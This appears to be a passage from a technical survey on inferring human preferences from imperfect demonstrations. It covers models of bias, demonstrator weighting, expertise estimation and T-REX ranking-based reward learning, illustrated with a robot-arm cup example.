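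Evans and colleagues also allow preferences to change as a reward comes closer. They multiply the value of an outcome at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how strongly the person discounts the future. With d in days and k = 1, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because 110/2 is 55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. On day 30, they switch to preferring the $100. A *naive* person doesn't foresee this change, while a *sophisticated* person does and plans around it.

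In their main example, a person walks along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A naive planner who prefers the café but gives in to temptation would do this. A sophisticated planner with the same preferences would take a longer route that avoids the shop. Over three episodes in which a person chose doughnuts twice and the café once, the model that allowed for inconsistency gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café. A model that didn't allow for it inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Someone guiding a robot arm may likewise set out on the wide path and cut the corner once the awkward reach is close. The start of that trajectory is evidence about what the person wants, even though the end contradicts it.

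To check the model, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same episodes. Of the 50 who saw all three, 54% thought that the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. In another experiment, people who had already seen evidence that the person liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation for the doughnuts. Other participants, who had no such evidence and wrote their own explanations, mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often. These results are good evidence that people consider explanations other than noise, but they don't establish that either the participants or the model were right, because the person in the episodes was fictional and had no preferences to check against. Another drawback is that a model with separate terms for beliefs, discounting and noise can explain a short recording in many ways.

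Demonstrators may also be getting better at the task, as they did at pressing buttons with a robot arm in Sakr and colleagues' study. A reward-learning method that weights the first attempt as heavily as the last ignores the information in this improvement. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models the demonstrator as someone still learning to act well. In one version, the person's average loss relative to the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. In another, their behaviour approaches a Boltzmann policy. The paper proves guarantees for some ways of inferring the reward in these settings and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

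### Attention as a cost

The theory of *rational inattention*, which the economist Christopher Sims developed, treats a lapse of attention as a choice. Looking carefully takes effort, so people look only as carefully as the stakes justify. They maximise

expected return − κ × information used

Here κ is the price of attention, and the information used measures how closely the person's choice depends on the actual situation. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that the best strategy has a familiar form:

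P(path | situation) is proportional to P(path) × exp(return/κ)

P(path) is how often the person takes that path across all situations. If they take every path equally often, the model is the same as the Boltzmann model with β = 1/κ. Otherwise, when they make mistakes, they tend to choose paths they take often.

Suppose the laptop stands beside the short path in a third of the runs. The person takes the wide path in 70% of those runs and 10% of the others, or 30% of runs overall. The formula gives ln(70/30) = ln(30/70) + gap/κ, so with κ = 1 the gap is 1.69. A Boltzmann learner that used only the runs with the laptop would infer 0.85, half the true value, because it would attribute the person's habit of taking the short path to a lack of concern for the laptop.

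The model therefore makes a testable prediction that a person will avoid the laptop more reliably if it appears more often, even if their preferences stay the same. But the learner needs information about which situations the person expected, and recordings of a single layout don't contain it. The basic version also treats all information as equally hard to acquire. Watching the cup in one's hand is probably easier than keeping track of a laptop at the edge of one's vision, which is a reason to give each feature its own β. Economists developed the theory for choices such as what to buy, so it is unclear how well it describes robot demonstrations.

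### Learning the bias from data

All of these models require someone to name the mistake in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid this by learning how the demonstrator plans. They wrote the behaviour as

behaviour = planner(reward)

and trained the planner from data along with the reward. For this they used a *differentiable* planner, one whose calculations gradual numerical adjustments can tune, as in the training of a neural network.

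The results were mixed. Learning the planner could give a better reward than assuming the wrong bias. But a differentiable planner only approximates an exact one, and the approximation lost far more accuracy than the learning gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that learners need a middle ground between learning human biases from data and relying on what researchers already know about them. Better neural planners may have reduced the loss from approximation since 2019, but a deeper difficulty would remain even with an exact planner and unlimited data.

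### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start from the same equation. Their learner already knows what the person would do in every state, so further observation can't help. The learner has to split this behaviour into a reward and a planner. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

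For a person who carries the cup close to the laptop, three of the possible explanations are

- The person wants nothing and moves this way whatever the reward is.
- The person wants to make exactly these movements and is perfectly rational.
- The person hates exactly these movements and always picks the worst option available.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out these three absurd explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Running an explanation's planner on its reward reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each absurd explanation consists of that description plus a few lines of code, so it is about as short as any explanation can be.

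A sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to record how strongly each bias acts. One experiment found that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Ideas of what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even one person may answer differently when asked again. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer but don't prove it, and their strongest result doesn't depend on it. If the reward's sign is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer, so favouring simple explanations can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

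This is worse than the ambiguity between β and the gap, which concerns only the size of a preference. It is also a practical risk because, without any assumption about the planner, whatever the robot does, some reward fits the person's behaviour and makes the robot's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

Nobody has to infer preferences without assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves see "no reason for despair". They note that people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, and modest ones narrow the answer a great deal. In the example where the person keeps clear 7 times in 10, assuming that they pick the better path more often than not is enough to establish that they prefer to keep clear. Assuming that β lies between 0.5 and 5 puts the reward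 gap somewhere from 0.17 to 1.69.

Other evidence narrows the possibilities further, but it also requires assumptions. Calibration works if people pursue a stated reward about as reliably as their own. Comparing two layouts works if the person wants the same thing in both. The theorem applies even to asking the person, because an answer is also behaviour, and a planner that always lies would explain it as well as an honest one. But learning from answers requires only the weak assumption that people mostly say what they want, which few would reject for a question about a laptop. The theorem rules out learning preferences with no assumptions, but it is not a strong argument against learning them with assumptions that someone has stated and can check.

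### What a wrong model costs

Any model of the demonstrator's mistakes will be slightly wrong, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the model's error grows. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) show that small biases can be constructed that produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. They checked their theory in control tasks with simulated and human data.

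The two laptop paths show how both can be true. If the model's error shifts the apparent rate of keeping clear from 70% to 71%, the inferred gap at β = 1 moves from 0.85 to 0.90. A shift from 99.9% to 99.99% is less than a tenth as large, but it moves the gap from 6.9 to 9.2. Small errors therefore distort the inferred gap most when the person almost never takes one of the options, because the learner then infers a great deal from very few events.

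Skalse and Abate's result about wrong assumptions on how actions change the state is an example of the bad case. It doesn't contradict the proportional limit, which holds only under Hong and Bhatia's assumptions, but it means that a correct β offers little protection if the person misjudges how the arm moves.

Correctly modelling a bias can reduce a learner's errors, and it can also let the learner infer more from a biased demonstrator than from a rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a person standing near a hole, with two rewards in opposite directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour gives no information about the two rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so a learner that knows about the optimism can infer which reward is larger. A learner that models the optimist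 as rational with some noise may instead conclude that they don't mind the hole.

A more detailed model is worth using when there is separate evidence for the particular fault, such as a person's own report that they thought the laptop was an empty case. Without such evidence, a cautious β is the better choice because, although it misses the structure in the mistakes, it won't lead to inferring a bias that the person doesn't have.

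### Keeping every reward that fits

A learner can also avoid committing to a detailed account of the mistakes and assume only a limit on how bad they are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep every reward under which

best possible return − demonstrator's return ≤ ε

where ε is the largest shortfall that someone is willing to assume for that demonstrator. With several demonstrators, each with their own ε, the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit. The result is the *feasible reward set*. It requires a fixed scale for rewards, because otherwise shrinking a reward would shrink every shortfall and any reward could pass.

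For the person who keeps clear of the laptop 7 times in 10, let g be the reward for the clear path minus the reward for the near path. If g is positive, the person loses 0.3g on average by sometimes taking the near path. If g is negative, they lose 0.7|g| on average by usually taking the clear one. Limiting the average loss to ε = 0.3 allows g to lie anywhere from −0.43 to 1. A second person keeps clear 95% of the time and has an ε of 0.03, which allows values from −0.03 to 0.6. This range lies inside the first, so it is also the set of values consistent with both people's demonstrations, and it rules out a strong preference for the path near the laptop.

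Kim and colleagues prove that if every ε is large enough, the set always contains the true reward, and that adding demonstrators never enlarges it. They also bound how wrong the remaining rewards can be. If some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small ε, then behaviour that is optimal under the true reward is nearly optimal under every reward left in the set. Another guarantee needs no near-optimal demonstrator. It holds if, for every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's ε rules it out. This requires demonstrators with varied knowledge and some small values of ε, because a large ε is safe but rules out few rewards.

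In the example, the set still contains g = 0, a reward that treats everything alike. To pick one useful reward, Kim and colleagues choose the one that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a poor baseline, such as random behaviour. The two people keep clear 82.5% of the time on average, and a random policy does so 50% of the time. Their advantage is therefore 0.325g, so the learner picks the largest allowed value of g, 0.6. This choice adds the assumption that the demonstrators are better than the baseline, and it tends to select rewards at the edge of the set.

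Kim and colleagues tried the method in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals. Each simulated demonstrator knew where only one portal led and otherwise took the best route without portals. They measured how far the optimal behaviour fell short under the learned reward, so a perfect reward would score zero. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. Most demonstrators didn't use any given portal, so a method that rewards frequent behaviour learned not to use it either.

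They found a similar pattern when they trained a small language model on arithmetic with five tools, using simulated demonstrators who could each use only one tool correctly. The learned score ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy IRL. A score that rated all answers equally would have reached 50%.

These are large differences, but both experiments used demonstrators whose knowledge fitted together as the theory requires. In the grid experiment, Kim and colleagues also set β to 1 for every demonstrator in the maximum entropy method rather than fitting it. Calibrated values would have made the test harder, although no value of β would let that method identify which portals people had missed.

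The computation is manageable for small problems. The learner solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation, with one variable for each state and one for each state-action pair. The grid has 400 cells and five actions, so it needs 2,400 variables. Larger problems need neural networks that only approximate the limits, and the exact guarantees no longer apply directly.

Finding ε is the harder problem, because in a real kitchen nobody knows how far a demonstrator falls short of an unwritten reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose limit and tightening it while monitoring how well the reward performs and how badly the demonstrations violate the limits. If the limit becomes too tight, the set no longer contains the true reward.

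The method also doesn't help when every demonstrator neglects the same thing. If they all focus on the cup and pass the laptop on either side at random, an ε of 0.3 allows any gap from −0.6 to 0.6. Adding a hundred more demonstrators like them would not change that range.

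## Weighting demonstrations by their quality

A learner that fits a single reward can count the better demonstrations more heavily. Suppose ten people each carry the cup past the laptop once. Eight are careful and pass at 30 cm, and two are careless and pass at 5 cm. The plain mean is 25 cm, a distance that nobody chose. With a weight of 1 for each careful demonstration and 0.1 for each careless one, the mean is

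(8 × 30 + 2 × 0.1 × 5) / (8 + 2 × 0.1) = 241/8.2 = 29.4 cm

A maximum entropy learner, which matches average features, would then aim for 29.4 cm instead of 25.

Weights also change how strong a preference appears. If 30 cm counts as keeping clear and 5 cm as passing near, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 gives a reward gap of ln(8/2) ≈ 1.39 without weights and ln(8/0.2) ≈ 3.69 with them. The larger figure may be closer to the truth if the two careless people ignored the laptop. But if they made ordinary slips of the kind that β already describes, β and the weights both correct for the same mistakes, which exaggerates the preference.

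The arithmetic is simple once the weights are known. Finding them is harder, because recordings don't come with a grade.

### Confidence scores

One solution is to have people watch some of the recordings and score them. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) define a *confidence score* as the probability that a recorded state and action came from an optimal demonstrator. They argue that scoring is easier than demonstrating, since a basketball fan can judge a play without being able to make it.

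If a share α of the data came from optimal demonstrators, Bayes' rule gives

P(state, action | optimal) = c × P(state, action) / α

where c is the confidence score. Giving every recorded moment a weight of c/α therefore makes the mixed data resemble data from optimal demonstrators alone. The average score serves as an estimate of α. With scores of 1 and 0.1 in the cup example, α is 0.82, the weights are 1.22 and 0.12, and the mean is again 29.4 cm.

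Scoring every moment would take too long, so Wu and colleagues developed two methods that need scores for only part of the data. Their two-step method trains a classifier to predict the missing scores and then weights all the data, so the classifier's errors carry over into the weights. The other method, IC-GAIL, mixes the learner's behaviour with the poor part of the data, in the proportions α and 1 − α. It then trains the learner until the mixture matches the whole dataset, without predicting any scores. Since the mixture and the dataset contain the same poor part, the learner's behaviour must then match the good part.

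Both methods produce only a policy. They build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a discriminator network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrations and rewards the policy for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as demonstrated. This reward is useful during training. But if the two-step method works ideally, the learner matches the good demonstrations exactly and the reward has the same value everywhere, so it contains no information about what the person wants.

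Wu and colleagues tested the methods on simulated walking and running robots. One optimal policy and two partly trained ones supplied equal amounts of data, and a fifth of the data had scores. Both methods clearly outperformed GAIL without weights and weighted GAIL that used only the scored fifth, although the gain was smaller for a two-legged walker. The scores came from a classifier trained in advance, not from people. Adding random noise to the scores did little harm in the one task where the researchers tried it.

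Human scorers' errors are probably less random. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* that a cautious person may score the same demonstration lower than an optimistic person would. A scorer who watches only the cup might give all ten demonstrations full marks. Later comparisons haven't always used human scores either. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) instead used the demonstrator's normalised reward, which nobody would know for a real person.

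### Tuning the weights against a ranking

It is usually easier to say which of two recordings is better than to give each a score. Zhang and colleagues' method, confidence-aware imitation learning, needs rankings for only a few trajectories and works out a weight for every recorded moment. It repeats four steps:

1. Make a trial update to the reward and policy, using the current weights.
2. Check whether the updated reward puts the ranked trajectories in the right order.
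3. Adjust the weights in the direction that would reduce any errors in the order.
4. Make the real update with the new weights.

Suppose someone ranks a careful demonstration above a careless one, but the trial reward gives the careful one a return of 4 and the careless one a return of 5. The error is 1, so the learner reduces the weight of moments that pushed the reward the wrong way, including moments in unranked recordings. Once the order is right, the error is zero and the weights stop changing. The ranking therefore determines the direction of the adjustment but provides little information about exactly how much to trust each recording.

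This method learns both a reward function and a policy because it uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL whose discriminator contains a reward. But Zhang and colleagues evaluated it by the policy's performance, so their results are only indirect evidence about the reward.

A real robot arm had to pick up a bottle, avoid an obstacle and put the bottle on a platform. The demonstrations ranged from nearly optimal paths to collisions, and 5% of them were ranked. The weighted policy succeeded in all 100 trials, compared with 33 for AIRL without weights. In a simulation of a two-link arm reaching for a target, the weighted policy's average return was −7.8, compared with −23.1 for Wu and colleagues' two-step method and −4.3 for an optimal policy. The advantage over the two-step method was not statistically significant in the other two simulations (p = 0.14 and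 0.10). The comparison also put the two-step method at a disadvantage, because the researchers gave it evenly spaced scores that they made up from the rankings.

On the two-link arm, ranking two of the 200 trajectories worked about as well (a return of −8.0) as ranking all of them (−7.8), which is encouraging for anyone with little time to label data. But the demonstrations came from five policies that ranged from worse than random to nearly optimal, so most comparisons were easy. It would be harder to tell a pass at 25 cm from one at 30 cm.

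### Estimating expertise from who gave each demonstration

If several people each give a number of demonstrations, a learner can estimate how skilled they are without any scores or rankings. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, treat each person as a mixture of the best policy and random choice:

P(action) = q × P(action under the best policy) + (1 − q) / number of actions

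Here q is the person's expertise, from 0 to 1. If there are two paths and the best policy always takes the one that keeps clear of the laptop, someone with q = 0.8 takes that path 90% of the time and someone with q = 0.4 takes it 70% of the time. The method, called ILEED, fits the best policy and everyone's expertise together. It can let q vary with the situation, so one person may be an expert at keeping the cup level and another at avoiding obstacles. It produces a policy but not a reward function.

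The figures of 90% and 70% also fit a best policy that keeps clear only 90% of the time, with expertise of 1 and 0.5. The learner can't determine which explanation is right from this one choice alone. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the learner can identify the best policy under certain conditions, but it needs to be given in advance how the skills needed in different situations are related.

In simulation, ILEED could learn from one competent demonstrator among ten. The competent one followed a good policy 99% of the time and the other nine followed it 1% of the time, acting randomly otherwise. In a task with moving obstacles, ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.18 for behavioural cloning. When three demonstrators were each expert at a different part of a task and almost random at the rest, the learned policy scored 0.70 and the best demonstrator scored 0.44.

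The gains with human data were smaller. Six people of varying skill controlled a robot arm that had to put a square nut on a peg. ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average across seven selections from their demonstrations, compared with 61.6% for the strongest behavioural cloning baseline. With all the data, both reached 78%. In chess endgames, ILEED estimated players' expertise without seeing their ratings. The estimates rose steadily with rating, but only from 0.921 in the lowest fifth of players to 0.933 in the highest.

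### Estimating expertise and the reward together

A person who always passes 5 cm from the laptop isn't acting randomly, so a low value of q describes them badly. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, therefore separate *accuracy*, meaning how close the reward that the person acts on is to the true reward, from *precision*, meaning how reliably the person acts on it. Their method, IRLEED, gives demonstrator i the reward

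Rᵢ = (θ + bᵢ) · φ

where φ is the list of features, θ holds the weights everyone shares and bᵢ is that person's deviation from them. Precision is the person's own rationality coefficient, βᵢ. When actions have certain outcomes,

P(trajectory | demonstrator i) is proportional to exp(βᵢ × return under Rᵢ)

The learner fits θ and every bᵢ and βᵢ together by making the demonstrations as probable as possible. Let mᵢ be the average features in person i's demonstrations minus the average that the model predicts for that person. Each update then changes the three quantities in proportion to

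- θ: β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + βₙmₙ
- bᵢ: βᵢmᵢ
- βᵢ: (θ + bᵢ) · mᵢ

The update to θ weights each person's demonstrations by their precision, β. Suppose one person keeps 4 cm farther from the laptop than the model predicts and another keeps 4 cm closer. If both have β = 1, their effects on θ cancel out. If the first has β = 2 and the second β = 0.5, the net effect is 2 × 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 6, which raises the shared reward for distance. The last update raises a person's precision when their demonstrations earn more than the model expects under the reward they seem to act on.

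Setting every bᵢ to zero and every βᵢ to 1 gives ordinary maximum entropy IRL. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that if everyone supplies the same number of trajectories, this method produces a policy whose true return equals the average of the demonstrators' returns. Their own method can do better but is not guaranteed to, because many values of θ fit as well as the true one.

The problem arises even with just two people and the two laptop paths. One person keeps clear of the laptop 88% of the time and the other 30%, so with β = 1 they appear to act on reward gaps of 1.99 and −0.85. These choices fit a shared gap of 2 with a deviation of −2.85 for the second person as well as they fit a shared gap of −0.85 with a deviation of 2.84 for the first. The learner could even set the shared reward to zero and explain both people's choices entirely by their deviations.

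The neural-network versions of the method discourage this by penalising large deviations. A light penalty on the squared deviations would put the shared gap at 0.57, halfway between the two people's gaps. That is better than the 0.36 from pooling the demonstrations, but still far from the true value if that is 2. This kind of penalty works best when people's errors are scattered evenly around the true reward.

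The first experiment met that condition. In a simulated grid world, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the demonstrators' deviations from a normal distribution centred on zero. They tried 121 combinations of accuracy and precision, each with five demonstrators who gave 40 trajectories, and repeated every combination 100 times. IRLEED's learned policy outperformed maximum entropy IRL by 30.3% on average. The gain was largest when demonstrators were precise but inaccurate, which suggests that modelling the deviations was important. In one example, the demonstrators visited a corner too often and maximum entropy IRL overestimated its reward, while IRLEED corrected most of the error. The researchers examined the learned reward itself only in this setting.

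For larger tasks, they added their model to inverse soft-Q learning (IQ), which represents both reward and policy with one function. The next table gives results from two standard simulations, balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). Each task had three simulated demonstrators, and the methods learned only from recordings. A score of 1 equals the best demonstrator's return.

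| Task and demonstrators | ILEED | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, imprecise and inaccurate | 1.38 | 0.96 | 1.56 |
| Cartpole, precise but inaccurate | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Lunar Lander, imprecise and inaccurate | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Lunar Lander, precise but inaccurate | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |

The score of 1.56 is high partly because the best of those demonstrators was weak, earning 260 points when a good one earns 500. On Lunar Lander, though, IRLEED was the only one of the three to outperform the best demonstrator in both of these settings. With clean demonstrations, IRLEED and IQ performed almost equally well.

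Another experiment combined recordings of a trained program playing two Atari games with recordings of skilled people. Adding the human data raised IRLEED's score in *Space Invaders* from 768 to 910 and in *Q\*bert* from 8,049 to 9,336, but made little difference to IQ's scores. The human recordings came from web browsers and had different colours and a different frame rate. IRLEED probably learned to allow for these differences rather than for poor play, since the people had higher average scores than the program.

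In a final test on a simulated hopping robot, the demonstrations came from an expert policy, a partly trained policy and a barely trained policy. IRLEED did better than IQ on this mixture but worse than it did when trained on the expert's data alone.

IRLEED can therefore yield a reward function, but most of the evidence for it concerns policies. In the control tasks and games, the deviations changed the estimated value of actions rather than the reward directly. Kim and colleagues prove that relying on βᵢ alone can fail. They construct datasets in which a mixture of the demonstrators is arbitrarily close to optimal. On these datasets, maximum entropy IRL with a separate β for each person, set from how suboptimal that person is, still infers a reward that is wrong by at least a fixed amount. Their proof doesn't cover a model that also includes deviations.

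### Good and bad stretches in one recording

Someone may pick up the cup and set it down perfectly but pass too close to the laptop in between. Giving the whole recording a weight of 0.1 wastes the good parts, while a weight of 1 keeps the mistake. Zhang and colleagues address this by weighting each moment separately. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) instead divides each recording into subtasks and keeps or discards each one whole.

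Their method starts by training a network that gives low weight to recordings whose actions, path or final state differ from most of the others. It then uses the recordings that pass this test to calculate the average and spread of the network's learned features for each subtask. A subtask's score is its *Mahalanobis distance* from that average, which measures distance relative to the usual spread. With one feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. If good passes average 30 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm, a pass at 5 cm scores 12.5. The method averages the score over the subtask and discards the subtasks with the highest averages.

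This averaging can hide short mistakes. If the cup is 5 cm from the laptop for a tenth of the subtask and 30 cm away for the rest, the score drops to 1.25. How many subtasks are discarded also matters. In a task where the robot put a nut on a peg, discarding 40 worked best, because discarding fewer left mistakes in and discarding more lost useful data.

Sojib and colleagues collected simulated demonstrations from an expert and five people without a technical background. Across four tasks, policies trained on all the data succeeded 65% of the time on average. Discarding whole recordings raised this to 71%, and discarding subtasks instead raised it only slightly more, to 73%.

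The difference was much larger on a real robot that had to put broccoli in a drawer and close it. The policy completed the task 70% of the time after bad subtasks were removed from the training data, 45% after whole recordings were removed, and 15% with all the data. Two of the researchers gave the 60 demonstrations and made mistakes in 20 of them on purpose, because collecting bad demonstrations from novices on a real robot could be dangerous. Training on only the 40 good recordings also gave 15%, so either the flawed recordings contained a lot of useful material or the results vary considerably between training runs.

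The researchers used the method's filtered dataset to train a policy, not a reward. An IRL method could use the same data, but the gaps would have to be marked. Otherwise, it might treat a discarded stretch as something the person chose to skip. Dividing the recordings is also difficult when people retry a failed step, because the attempts no longer line up with the expected subtasks. Someone who nearly hits the laptop and then steers away shows the robot how to recover, but a filter may discard the recovery along with the mistake.

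### When the majority is wrong

Methods that estimate quality without scores or rankings often rely on agreement between demonstrations. This works as long as good demonstrations agree with one another and bad ones don't. Suppose the numbers in the first example are reversed, so that two people pass at 30 cm and eight at 5 cm. The plain mean is 10 cm. If the learner gives the two careful people a weight of 0.1 because they differ from the majority, the mean falls to 5.6 cm, which is even further from the 30 cm it should learn.

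*Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) describes this effect in methods that learn confidence scores. When poor demonstrations form the largest group, the scores tend to shift in their favour. Sojib and colleagues explicitly assume that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones. The experiment with one competent demonstrator in ten is consistent with this effect, because the other nine acted almost at random and so didn't share an alternative behaviour.

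In the data, a random majority appears as a wide scatter around one tight cluster, while a consistent majority forms a tight cluster of its own. When there are two tight clusters, their sizes don't show which is better, so someone has to compare a recording from each. Zhang and colleagues' result with two ranked trajectories suggests that even one such comparison could help a great deal.

### When a difference in taste looks like a lack of skill

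A person who always keeps 15 cm from the laptop may want less room than the other demonstrators. ILEED cannot represent this because it treats every departure from the best policy as randomness. IRLEED can represent it as a deviation bᵢ, but it treats the deviation as an inaccuracy and leaves it out of the final reward. For a robot that serves only this person, θ + bᵢ would be the better reward.

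Repeated demonstrations can help distinguish a preference from a lack of skill. Someone who passes at 14, 15 and 16 cm probably has a target in mind, while someone who passes at 3, 12 and 30 cm has the same average but much less control. A preference should also persist after practice and when the controls change. These signs aren't conclusive, because an awkward reach can produce equally consistent distances. Asking the person is often quicker.

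Sojib and colleagues tested whether filtering would discard valid alternatives as errors. In 20 demonstrations the robot picked up a pot by its left handle, in 20 by its right handle, and in 20 it made mistakes. The first stage of their method identified all the mistakes and kept both valid styles. But those styles were equally common, so the test doesn't show whether the method would keep a rare one.

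### When everyone makes the same mistake

No choice of weights can correct an error that all the demonstrations share, because a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest values in the data. If every demonstrator passes between 5 and 30 cm from the laptop but would prefer 40 cm, the weighted average can't exceed 30 cm.

Giving each person a separate deviation doesn't solve this either. If every person's reward for distance is too low by the same amount, the model can include that amount in θ and set all the deviations to zero. A penalty on deviations also favours this solution. The policies that outperformed every demonstrator on Lunar Lander could do so because the demonstrators had different faults.

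A mistake that all the demonstrators share is hard to detect because their distances are close together, just as they would be if everyone were skilled. A method based on agreement will therefore rate them all as reliable. Detecting the mistake requires new demonstrations, either with a different control device or in a layout where both paths take the same effort. If everyone's distance then changes, the equipment or the original layout probably caused the mistake.

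## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

Ranking demonstrations can take a learner outside the range of its data, which weighting them cannot do. Suppose people move the arm past the laptop at distances of 5, 15 and 30 cm, and someone who watches the recordings prefers 15 cm to 5 and 30 cm to 15. A learner can treat these preferences as evidence that more distance earns more reward, and it will then score 40 cm above anything in the data. *Extrapolation* means correctly scoring behaviour that is better than any demonstration. The ranking alone doesn't guarantee it, because the same preferences fit both a reward that levels off at 40 cm and a reward that keeps rising. A reward that keeps rising would send the arm as far from the laptop as it can reach.

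T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), introduced by Brown and colleagues in 2019, learns a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, rather than one that makes them all look good. Earlier methods also learned from rankings, but their rewards were weighted sums of hand-made features. T-REX uses a neural network that can work directly from images, and it needs only the recorded states, not the actions.

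### From a ranking to a reward

T-REX has five steps:

1. Someone ranks the recorded trajectories from worst to best, either by comparing pairs or by rating each one.
2. The learner draws thousands of pairs of short excerpts and labels each pair with the order of the trajectories they came from.
3. A neural network scores every state in an excerpt, and the scores add up to the excerpt's return.
4. Training adjusts the network so that the excerpt from the better trajectory tends to have the higher return.
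5. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the finished reward.

The fourth step needs a measure of how badly the current reward explains the ranking. T-REX turns the returns of two trajectories into a probability:

P(j is better than i) = exp(return of j) / (exp(return of i) + exp(return of j))

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It is also the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options with β = 1. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the correct order. The loss is 0.13 if the reward of the better trajectory is 2 points higher than that of the worse one, and 2.13 if it is 2 points lower.

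Suppose three recordings of the coffee task differ in two features. Progress is how far the cup got, in tens of centimetres, and collisions are the number of times the arm bumped something.

| Recording | Progress | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| A (worst) | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C (best) | 5 | 1 |

For simplicity, suppose the return is a weighted sum of the two features. If both weights are zero, every return is zero and the ranking of each of the three pairs has a probability of 50%. The total loss is then 3 × ln 2, or 2.08. A reward of zero everywhere can explain any behaviour in ordinary IRL, but here it does no better than guessing.

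Training then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Each pair contributes the features of the better recording minus those of the worse one, multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. The differences are (2, −1) for B over A, (3, −2) for C over A and (1, −1) for C over B. Each wrong order starts with a probability of 1/2, so the contributions add up to (3, −2), and one step at a learning rate of 0.1 gives weights of (0.3, −0.2). The reward now increases with progress and decreases with collisions, and the loss drops to 1.09.

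With weights of (0.5, −0.5), the loss is 0.59 and the returns of A, B and C are −0.5, 1 and 2. Under this learned reward, a new trajectory that covers 90 cm without a collision, (9, 0), has a return of 4.5. This is well above C's return, although nobody demonstrated a similar trajectory.

Doubling the weights to (1, −1) lowers the loss again, to 0.18, without changing the order of any trajectories. The size of a learned reward therefore depends partly on how long training lasts, which is a reason to rescale it before use.

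This procedure also takes much less computation than maximum entropy IRL, which before each update has to work out how someone would behave under the current reward. Learning from a ranking is a classification problem, so it doesn't require a simulator or a robot until the reward has been learned.

### How long the excerpts are and when they start

Twelve recordings yield only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network. Comparing excerpts instead provides many more training examples. A trajectory of 1,000 steps contains 951 different excerpts of 50 steps, so two such trajectories yield about 900,000 pairs of excerpts. These pairs aren't independent evidence, though, because a single judgement determines all their labels.

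Some of those labels will be wrong. C is the best recording, but it includes a collision. If an excerpt from C contains that collision and the excerpt from A contains none, training raises the collision's score. Most excerpts would also provide no information about collisions, since in a recording of 1,000 steps only about one 50-step excerpt in 20 would include C's single collision. Longer excerpts are more likely to be labeled correctly, but they overlap more and make it harder for the network to identify which states account for the labels.

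Brown and colleagues used excerpts of 50 steps for simulated robots and 50 to 100 observations for most Atari games. In the driving game *Enduro*, short excerpts led to a policy that scored no points, so the researchers instead used nearly complete trajectories and kept only one frame in every three to six.

The timing of the excerpts also matters, because a late excerpt from A may show the cup closer to its destination than an early excerpt from C, and the label would then favor the excerpt showing less progress. In the Atari games, the excerpt from the better trajectory therefore never started earlier than the one from the worse trajectory. This worked better than choosing both starting points freely. It also encourages the network to give higher scores to later states, which suits moving a cup steadily towards a goal but would be much less suitable for a task such as holding a tray still.

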